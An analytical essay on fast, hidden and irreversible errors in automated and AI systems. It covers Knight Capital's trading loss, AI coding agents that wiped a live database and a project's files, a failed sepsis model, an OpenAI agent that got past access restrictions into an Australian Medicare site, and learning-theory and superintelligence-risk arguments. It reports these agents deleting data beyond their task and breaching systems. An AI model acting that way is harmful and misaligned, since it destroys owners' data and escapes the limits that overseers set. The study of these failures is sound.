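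The program received customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. The fault did no harm as long as the function stayed off.

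In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old function on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the setting in the old way and started Power Peg. The program turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 stocks, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Its loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading.

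Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the response took most of the 45 minutes. The position was accumulating in an account that combined trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too.

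An AI agent can also make an error worse by trying to fix it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error. The simple model of a race leaves out the possibility that a hurried response does more harm than a slow one.

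Knight had a chance to prevent all of this before the first bad trade. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the trading program and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### Two deletions by AI agents

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, gave a routine task to the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which erased the company's live database in about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*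 (Leib, 2026). The disruption lasted 30 hours, although the hosting company, Railway, eventually restored the data.

The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens with different levels of access, and this one gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, which carried it out immediately, so a person watching the screen could not have stopped the deletion once the command was sent.

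This case counts as an error in the sense used here if the system did not foresee the harmful effects. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it was wrong about which data it was deleting, and the case fits the definition. But it also knew that this kind of command was dangerous. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and called deleting a volume the most destructive action possible. A language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, however, because the model may just be generating a plausible story.

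The account of the second deletion comes only from one developer, who posted it on Reddit and later removed the post. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published in September 2026, the developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a clean-up script written by the agent, which failed to recognise certain links between folders in Windows and also damaged the project's Git data, where older versions of the files were stored. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also attributes the loss to mishandled junctions, which are links that make a folder appear to be in one place when its contents are in another. A script that fails to recognise a junction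 while deleting a temporary folder can delete the real files that the junction links to.

At 468 files a second, the script can delete many files before anyone stops it. If the script worked at a steady rate and the developer took an average of one minute to notice, the table above gives an 82% chance of noticing before the script finished. Yet even if the developer stopped the script as soon as they noticed, the average loss would be about 23,000 files, nearly half the total. A correction rate that counted every interrupted deletion as a success would make the outcome look much better than it was.

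### Limits that act at machine speed

Engineers can reply that people do not have to react in time, because software can stop an error as fast as other software can make it. Stock markets have worked this way for decades. Except late in the day, US exchanges now pause trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. These *circuit breakers* tripped four times in March 2020, and nobody had to work out why prices were falling before trading stopped.

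A limit of this kind would have prevented most of Knight's losses. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, so if they grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight had the technology to stop orders automatically, since it already used automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading strategies.

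Another option is to delay the harm. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but its API did not, as Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48 hours to the API. If customers take an average of one minute to notice a missing database, the change raises their chance of noticing in time from 14% to nearly 100%. The delay helps less when losses are harder to notice. If customers take a day on average, 86% would notice within 48 hours, and if they take a week on average, 25% would.

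Software can also check each action before the agent takes it, so nobody has to catch the error afterward. The automatic check in Anthropic's coding study did this, though it still let some dangerous commands through.

All of these safeguards work only if the designer has chosen in advance a quantity that rises when harm is being done. Market-wide circuit breakers are triggered by moves in the index, but Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in almost equal amounts, so it could have lost its $460 million with little effect on the index. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and helped to move the price by more than 5%. In the other 79, a limit on price changes might never have been triggered.

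The designer also has to know what normal activity looks like. A rule that paused an agent after 100 deletions would have stopped the September script in about a fifth of a second. But programmers routinely delete thousands of temporary files. If the rule kept interrupting them, they would raise the threshold or approve each request without reading it, much as the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

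A limit is also useless if the harm can come by a route it doesn't cover. Knight had a rule that rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including all 212 that caused the trouble. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours on every route except its API, which the agent used. Another customer had already lost a database through that gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent. Railway closed the gap only after the PocketOS case, which became public on 25 April and drew millions of views.

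Finally, stopping has to be safe. Knight could have stopped sending orders at any time without making its position worse. A system that balances a power grid or flies an aircraft cannot just switch off, so its designers must work out in advance what it should do when it hits a limit.

The most useful limits depend least on predicting the cause of a failure. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its program with those entering it. Such a control would have caught the millions of orders sent in response to 212 incoming ones, whatever the fault was and even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed. Limits like this work well for harms that software can count, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent. They help much less when the harm comes from outputs that look normal but are wrong.

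### The arithmetic of a hidden error

The total harm from a repeated error is roughly the number of errors per day, times the number of days before it is detected, times the harm each one does. An error that repeats slowly can therefore do as much damage as one that repeats quickly if it stays hidden long enough.

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, so 100 are wrong each day. Staff check 100 outputs a day, chosen at random. They have about a 1% chance of finding a wrong one on any given day, so finding the first takes about 100 days on average. By then the system has produced about 10,000 wrong outputs.

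That is an average, and luck makes a large difference. There is a 37% chance that the staff find nothing in the first 100 days and a 5% chance that they find nothing in the first 300, by which time there would be 30,000 wrong outputs.

Making the system more accurate would not change the number of wrong outputs expected before the staff find one. If one output in 100,000 were wrong, there would be 10 wrong outputs a day instead of 100, but the staff would need about 1,000 days to find one, and the total by then would again be about 10,000. The error rate cancels out, so the expected total is the number of outputs per day divided by the number of checks per day. It grows if usage rises faster than checking does. Better accuracy still helps, because the harm accumulates more slowly and people have longer to discover the problem in some other way.

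The example assumes that checkers recognise every wrong output they see. If they recognise only half, the expected total doubles to 20,000. If a wrong output looks right to everyone who examines it, random checks will never find the problem.

Other assumptions make the example too pessimistic. Staff can target their checks instead of choosing outputs at random. Suppose all the wrong outputs come from one kind of request that makes up 1% of the traffic. If the staff knew which kind and spent all 100 checks on it, they would find a wrong output in about a day, after roughly 100 had gone out. Recipients may also notice errors. If one in 100 people who received a wrong output recognised it and complained, the company would hear about the problem within a day or so on average, even if it checked nothing. Errors stay hidden for months mainly when the people affected cannot tell that anything is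 wrong.

### A sepsis alarm that failed silently

Hospital patients are often in that position. Sepsis, for example, is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, provided hospitals with a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and alerted staff if the score was high. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

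Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Doctors notice a sepsis model's false alarms, but a case it misses produces no alert. A doctor who diagnoses the sepsis without the model's help has little reason to ask why no alert appeared, and a doctor who also misses it may never learn that one should have. To find these failures, Wong and colleagues had to start with the patients who had sepsis and then check the scores the model had given them.

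The 67% miss rate does not measure harm, because staff recognised many of the missed patients themselves. The study did not estimate how many patients were worse off because of the model. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whom doctors had not treated promptly, and these were the patients it could help.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found another reason the original model's weakness had been hard to see. Its area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model seems to have picked up the doctors' suspicions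 from the record. A hospital that judged it on the whole stay would have found it accurate, even though its predictions added little to what doctors already suspected.

### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

An outside test found the sepsis model's failures. The discovery that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website was largely a by-product of another incident.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's description of the model's task: to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it discovered a way into the non-public part of a site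 that reports statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament make it possible to date each step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence:

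| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that its site has a security flaw | 88 |

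Detection took at most 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before telling the agency. Another day and a half passed because OpenAI wrote to a public tips inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day. OpenAI's models had also accessed the sites of three other Australian public bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them heard even later, on 18 and 24 September.

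The two delays have different remedies. Better monitoring might have shortened the first, and OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring. OpenAI could have shortened the second by deciding sooner to tell someone. It concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. The distinction made little difference to the agency, which could not fix its site until it knew about the flaw, and by then 84 days had passed.

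OpenAI detected the breach partly by luck. It found the breach while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, a review it started because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that incident, detection might have taken much longer. Even after noticing the breach, OpenAI didn't yet fully understand it. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence that credentials were accessed, but its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

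It is doubtful whether this was an error in the sense used here. OpenAI did not intend the breach, but the agent may have foreseen it. Before turning to the Medicare site, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency's site, which suggests it had met access restrictions and was looking for ways past them. On Shah and colleagues' broad definition of knowing, this evidence points towards misalignment.

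The evidence for the innocent explanation has weakened. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported in September that the site's code directed visitors to an unprotected address, so the agent might only have followed directions. But OpenAI's email, which became public later, described a way of making the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, which is hard to do just by following links. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, and without them outsiders can't tell what the agent thought it was doing. The case is better evidence about delays in detection than about mistakes, since an honest mistake in the same logs would have been at least as easy to overlook.

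### When speed and concealment combine

The total harm from an error depends on how fast it does damage multiplied by how long it goes undetected. An error that does damage ten times as fast and stays hidden ten times as long therefore does a hundred times the harm.

Fortunately, faster errors tend to be easier to notice. In the sampling example, a tenfold rise in the error rate cut the detection delay to a tenth. PocketOS's customers lost their bookings, and Knight's managers could see billions of dollars of unwanted shares on a screen. An error that does a lot of harm quickly usually harms someone who will complain. This supports the skeptics, because errors that are both fast and hidden should be rarer than they would be if speed and concealment were independent.

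An error can still be both hidden and fast, as Knight's was. The defect stayed hidden for seven years because it did nothing, and it became fast only when new code switched it on. Sampling more orders would not have helped, because Power Peg produced no wrong orders before 1 August. To find the defect, someone would have had to retest code that nobody used or check that all eight servers had the new version. A dormant defect like this gives earlier checks no errors to find, and once active it does its harm before later checks can stop it. An AI system could have a similar defect if it behaved well on every kind of input it had met so far but badly on a kind it had not.

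An error isn't harmful just because it is fast or hidden. A script that wipes 48,000 temporary files is as fast as one that wipes a live project, but the only harm may be the few minutes a computer takes to recreate them. Hidden errors can be just as trivial. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the four bodies in the OpenAI case, the agents' activity went unnoticed for weeks, but the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. Power Peg did no harm for almost all of the time it was broken.

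Fast or hidden errors that do no damage are probably far more common than the published record suggests, because journalists and regulators write about the nine-second deletion that takes down a business, not the one that empties a cache. The incidents described here show that fast and hidden errors can do serious damage, but the argument about catastrophe depends on what share of them do any damage, which these incidents can't establish.

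## Irreversible errors and the limits of learning from mistakes

Errors can also go uncorrected because nobody can undo them. Two deletions in late 2026 had different outcomes mainly because only one of the owners had a working backup.

### A professor's notes and a television season

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) quotes the message he came back to, in which Claude said it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, and that the files could not be restored. But Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude recovered them through Dropbox, a file storage service.

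Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that Claude could not reach Dropbox's record of earlier versions. That is plausible, because Dropbox keeps the record on its own servers. The recovery is not in dispute, but the claim that Claude could not reach the record is an inference, because Cross also says that nobody has disclosed how Claude got access to the files.

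Claude was therefore wrong about whether its own error was reversible. This is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, since Claude also judged which of those actions were reversible.

The Swedish case turned out differently from the first reports. On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The newspaper's sources said that the agent had deleted the whole project, that it could not be recreated, and that hundreds of days of work were lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

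TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that a backup had failed and that the cause was the "human factor" and "not AI". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought her comments did not rule out all AI involvement. Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that an investigation by TV4 had found no AI involvement. TV4 may have wanted to protect its supplier, but its investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, so this was probably not an AI error.

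The season was not lost for good either, because the raw footage survived and Mastiff is re-editing the show for broadcast in 2027. The comparison with Baude is still useful because a working backup would have saved the season no matter who deleted it.

### Building a way back

The same deletion can take an afternoon to repair, take several months, or be permanent, depending on which copies survive. Baude had a copy of the finished work, while Mastiff had only the material to remake it, and might have lost that too if the raw footage had been on the same server with no other copy. Engineers can therefore often make an error reversible without making the AI system any more reliable.

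Suppose someone or something deletes a project once every 10 years, and the backup fails 5% of the time. The owner will lose the project permanently about once in 200 years. With a second backup that also fails 5% of the time, independently of the first, the loss will happen about once in 4,000 years. But if the command that deletes the project also deletes both backups, the loss will happen about once in 10 years.

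The main weakness of backups against agents is that an agent can damage the backup too. The script that reportedly wiped 48,218 files in September also damaged the project's Git data, which was on the same machine. According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to modify only a copy. The instruction failed because the agent misidentified which files belonged to the copy. Cross recommends giving an agent permission to change only the files it needs, and keeping the version history somewhere the agent can't write. These restrictions work even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing.

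Backups can also fail silently, as Mastiff's seems to have done. A broken backup does no harm until someone needs it, so the only way to find the fault earlier is to practise restoring files. Suppose a backup system breaks once every five years on average. If its owner tests it once a year, a fault will go unnoticed for an average of about six months, and the system will be out of order roughly 10% of the time. With monthly tests, it will be out of order less than 1% of the time.

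### Harms that have no backup

A backup can restore data, but it can't undo what has already happened because of the data. If an agent emails a patient's records to a stranger, the hospital still has the records, but the stranger has read them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives other examples of irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, crashes of robotic vehicles and discriminatory prison sentences. A court can overturn a sentence and award compensation, but it can't return the years already served.

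Plaut and colleagues call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, however few people it affects. Most of their examples are therefore far smaller than the society-wide harms in the catastrophic tail, but they also mention accidents with autonomous weapons, and their mathematics applies at any scale.

Engineers can still reduce irreversible harms, but they have to prevent the errors instead of correcting them afterward. A hospital can require a second doctor's approval, and a surgical robot can make its early mistakes on a simulator. But some errors appear only with real patients, and the robot can't learn to avoid those through trial and error.

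### When good average performance is enough

Developers often improve AI systems by letting them act and then retraining them on their mistakes. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described when this would be good enough. He called a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

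His formal version compares the AI system with an *aligned* one, which acts as people want. It uses three quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions the system makes.
- *k* is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes a decision, its developers have been able to train it on everything up to *k* decisions earlier.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the largest loss that one decision can cause, assuming that the system acts as people want from then on.

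Because of the assumption in its definition, *ρ* measures lasting damage. If an agent deletes a file and a well-behaved agent would restore it a minute later, the loss is one minute's use of the file. If no later action could restore it, the loss is the file's whole value.

Christiano wants the system's total shortfall, compared with the aligned system, to grow no faster than *ρk*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision would then shrink as experience accumulates. With a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total shortfall is only ten times as high, so the limit on the average falls to a tenth.

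The argument has three steps. The first is to replace the aligned system's decisions with the real system's decisions one at a time and add up the loss from each replacement. The sum is the total shortfall, and no single loss can exceed *ρ*. The second is to recognize that researchers already study this sum in *online learning*, in which a learner improves as it makes decisions. The third is to apply a standard result from that field, which limits the sum to roughly *ρ*√*T* when the delay is a single decision. A longer delay multiplies this limit by *k*.

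The standard result holds only for learning problems with a mathematical property called convexity, which neural networks lack. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks, but his reasons were informal. He also started by assuming that people can work out exactly how good each decision was, though he acknowledged that they can't.

If the bound holds, nobody has to anticipate unusual situations before the system encounters them. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but its new mistakes become training data and it adapts. The harm in the meantime is limited because the system makes few decisions before it is retrained, and none of them can do much damage.

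To see how the bound depends on the stakes, take a company worth $1 million that lets an AI system make a million decisions, with a retraining delay of 10 decisions. The square root of a million is 1,000, so the bound is *ρ* × 10 × 1,000. (Christiano's formula leaves out a constant multiplier, which is set to 1 here.)

| Largest loss from one decision (*ρ*) | Bound on the total shortfall | Share of the company's value |
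|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,000 | 1% |
| $10 | $100,000 | 10% |
| $100 | $1 million | 100% |
| $1 million | $10 billion | 1,000,000% |

In the top row, the company can watch the average and ignore individual decisions. In the bottom row, one decision can destroy the company, and the bound guarantees only that it won't lose more than $10 billion, which is more than it could lose anyway. The system might never make the ruinous decision, but this kind of learning can't provide assurance that it won't.

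The promise already guarantees nothing useful in the third row, where the largest possible loss is $100, or one ten-thousandth of the company's value. Average performance can stop being a guide even when no single decision could cost the company everything.

Long experience helps only if the value at stake grows with the number of decisions. If the system makes 100 million decisions worth $1 each, the bound in the top row rises to $100,000, which is just 0.1% of the new total. But a company or society that can be ruined only once does not become a hundred times as valuable just because its software has made a hundred times as many decisions.

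Faster agents also weaken the bound. If retraining takes a week, the delay *k* is 1,000 decisions for an agent that makes 1,000 a week, and a million for one that makes a million. The damage that could occur before retraining is *ρk*, so it is a thousand times greater for the faster agent, even though its individual decisions are no more dangerous.

Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding the right objective to train a system on from the problem of making sure the system never fails badly, even once. He set the second problem aside without claiming that the world is low-stakes.

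### Harm from many small decisions

Christiano warned that AI could cause enormous harm even where every decision is low-stakes, if people don't understand what it is doing. He imagined a world where safeguards force any big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No single step would be a disaster, but the situation could still get steadily worse.

Suppose an AI system schedules inspections for a city's water pipes. It postpones each one by a few days, which saves money and causes no leaks that anyone notices. The managers see the savings, score the decisions as good and retrain the system on those scores. Ten years later, much of the network is close to failure. An engineer could have reversed any one postponement by inspecting that pipe the next day, but nobody can quickly replace a whole network of worn-out pipes.

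The square-root bound gives no protection if people score harmful decisions as good ones. The bound guarantees that the system will learn to do well by the standard on which people train it, so in that case more training makes things worse. Limiting the damage from each decision gives people more time to correct the system, but they can't use that time until they recognise the problem.

### Why a learner can't explore a trap

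Large losses from single decisions cause a different difficulty, which a simple game illustrates. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner chooses between two options. Option A always gives 1 point. Option B either always gives 2 points or always gives nothing, and the learner doesn't know which.

If the learner can always go back to A, it can simply try B once. If B gives 2 points, it sticks with B and loses nothing. If B gives nothing, it returns to A, having lost 1 point out of a possible 1,000.

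Now suppose the bad version of B also ends the game. Researchers call an action like this a *trap*. The table shows how far the learner falls short of the best possible score, which is 2,000 if B is good and 1,000 if B is a trap.

| When the learner first tries B | Shortfall if B is good | Shortfall if B is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Round 501 | 500 | 500 |
| Never | 1,000 | 0 |

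The two shortfalls add up to 1,000 no matter when the learner tries B, so no strategy can keep both below 500, even one that chooses at random. A longer game doesn't help, since with a million rounds the shortfalls add up to a million. Experience with A doesn't help either, because a learner that has chosen A 500 times knows no more about B than it did at the start.

Plaut and colleagues explain that most online learning theory avoids this problem through its assumptions. Some models assume that actions have no lasting effect. Others let actions change the world but assume that the learner can always return to its earlier state, or that someone regularly resets the world, as in a video game. Those assumptions are reasonable for a program that learns to play chess, but not for a robotic vehicle, which can't drive off a bridge and then try again.

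### Asking instead of trying

People usually learn about traps by asking someone who already knows about them, and rarely by falling into them. Plaut and colleagues study an AI agent that can likewise consult a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor.

In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never sees this chance. Multiplying these chances over all the rounds gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

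Multiplying an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round gives a much stricter measure of safety than averaging them. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round is, on average, only 0.1 percentage points less safe than a perfect mentor, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

Plaut and colleagues want the agent to meet two conditions as the number of rounds grows. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help should fall towards zero. The second condition matters because an agent that asks every time is as safe as the mentor but never does anything by itself.

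The agent also needs a way to apply the advice it receives to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most a constant, *L*, times the distance between the two situations.

Even with that assumption, the task is provably impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

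The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other. If the agent asks too few questions, it has to guess in most sections and will often be wrong. For instance, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, the agent gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections and can expect to make about 450,000 wrong choices. Each wrong choice has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of getting through all of them without one is roughly 1 in 77,000.

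The agent in this proof never faces an obviously dangerous decision, but it still fails because small risks accumulate in a world too complicated to learn from a limited number of questions.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) and that the mentor follows one of them. The set can be infinite, but it can't be so flexible that it fits every pattern of behaviour. Researchers measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension* or the stricter *Littlestone dimension*, and one of these must be finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be partly random, so that an opponent can't choose each one exactly.

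The algorithm that meets both conditions asks the mentor for help in two cases. It asks at random moments and gives more weight to the policies that have matched the mentor's answers so far, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be, because the algorithm acts alone only when it has relevant advice.

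Asking for help avoids the trap. In the game above, a mentor who knows that B ends the game can tell the learner, who then never has to try it. Plaut and colleagues say that if a set of policies is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with that risk, provided the agent can ask for help.

However, the guarantee can take an extremely long time to become useful, depending on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of rounds with questions falls to 10% after a million rounds. With 10 numbers, the bound is still about 72% after a million rounds and takes 10^42 rounds to reach 10%. An actual agent might do much better than these upper limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

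The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor will too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

In practice, the agent must also recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that explanation is accurate, nothing about the situation would have seemed unusual enough to prompt a question. In one of their proofs, Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption of local generalization, and the agent then has to avoid every mistake, which they show to be impossible.

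The 2024 model is also limited because it measures the agent's performance against how well the mentor would have done in the same sequence of situations. But an agent's actions can change which situations it faces next, as when it drives a car down the wrong road. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where actions have lasting effects and no one ever resets the world. The agent stays safe, earns a high reward and needs help less and less often. The paper describes the result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can do this in an unknown, high-stakes environment.

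### Methods that have to work the first time

Asking for help only works if someone knows the answer. Nobody has supervised an AI system that could kill everyone, so there is no mentor for that task with a track record to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base an argument on this lack of experience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which opposes developing *superintelligence*, or AI far more capable than people.

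Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI systems could kill everyone and a time after. Before that point, developers can watch their safety methods fail, work out why and try again. After it, a serious enough failure leaves nobody to try again. Developers can therefore test their methods only while failure is survivable, but those methods have to work on the first attempt once it isn't.

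Yudkowsky made the same point in Time magazine in 2023, in a passage reproduced in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that humanity has usually learned from its mistakes and tried again, but that it could not do so after getting superhuman AI wrong. He and Soares worry mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals people didn't intend, rather than error in the sense used here. But the reasoning applies to any failure that nobody survives, including an honest mistake.

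*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem of artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. Engineers can't physically repair a probe after launch. They can fit it with an antenna and send it new software, but the post mocks the idea that this solves the problem, since the antenna and the software can fail too. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update meant to improve how it charged its batteries. The update overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

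Many space probes have worked on their only attempt because engineers prepared for them with extreme care. The argument establishes that there will be a first attempt with no second chance, but not that it will fail. A commenter defending Yudkowsky under *Irretrievability* similarly explains that the post is about the lack of a second chance and that the reasons for expecting great difficulty are elsewhere. However, the comparison with probes understates the danger, since engineers who lose a probe can learn from the loss before they build the next one.

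### Whether gradual progress removes the problem

That commenter also describes the critics' usual complaint that talk of a "critical first try" misleads people about how much they can learn from earlier failures. The complaint is strongest if AI improves gradually. In the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, Shah and colleagues explicitly assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps as inputs such as computing power and research effort gradually increase. If that holds, developers can test a safety method on each system before moving to a slightly more capable one, and flaws should show up while they are still manageable.

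A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that methods developed where people can survive failure must still carry over to a situation where "failure kills the observer," even if the transition is gradual. The commenter sees this difference in consequences as the important one, however smooth the transition.

Both sides are partly right, and a simple example shows where. Suppose each new AI system can do 1% more damage than the last, and humanity can recover from any damage up to some limit. One system falls just short of the limit, and its successor just exceeds it. The two are nearly identical, so a method that works on the first will probably work on the second. The critics have the better argument at this step, because crossing the limit changes the consequences of failure much more than its probability.

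The reply from the discussion becomes stronger as the steps continue. After 70 more steps, the latest system can do about twice as much damage as the limit. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a failure that killed everyone, the chance of surviving all 70 would be 49%. Survivors would have a record with no such failures, just as they would if the risk had been zero. They might still learn of the risk from lesser failures, but only if those resemble the fatal kind.

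Continuity also doesn't change Christiano's *ρ*, the largest possible loss from one decision. Continuity limits how much AI systems change from one test to the next, whereas *ρ* depends on what people let those systems control. A company could improve a system by only 1% and then connect it to an entire power grid overnight. Staged adoption would avoid that, but people would have to choose it, because gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee gradual deployment.

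The assumption that AI progress is continuous also does not guarantee enough time between steps. Shah and colleagues describe progress as continuous relative to its inputs, not to calendar time, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. If developers need three months to study how a system fails and a new system arrives every month, they will always be about three systems behind. The gap between the systems they understand and the systems they use would then be significant, even though each step is small.

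The single-try argument works better for misalignment than for honest error. A system with harmful goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to achieve them, so its behaviour could change abruptly at the point where failure stopped being survivable. An honest mistake doesn't depend on whether the system could get away with it. An agent that confuses test data with live data should do so about as often just below the limit of survivable failure as just above it, so developers can find the confusion while the damage is still small.

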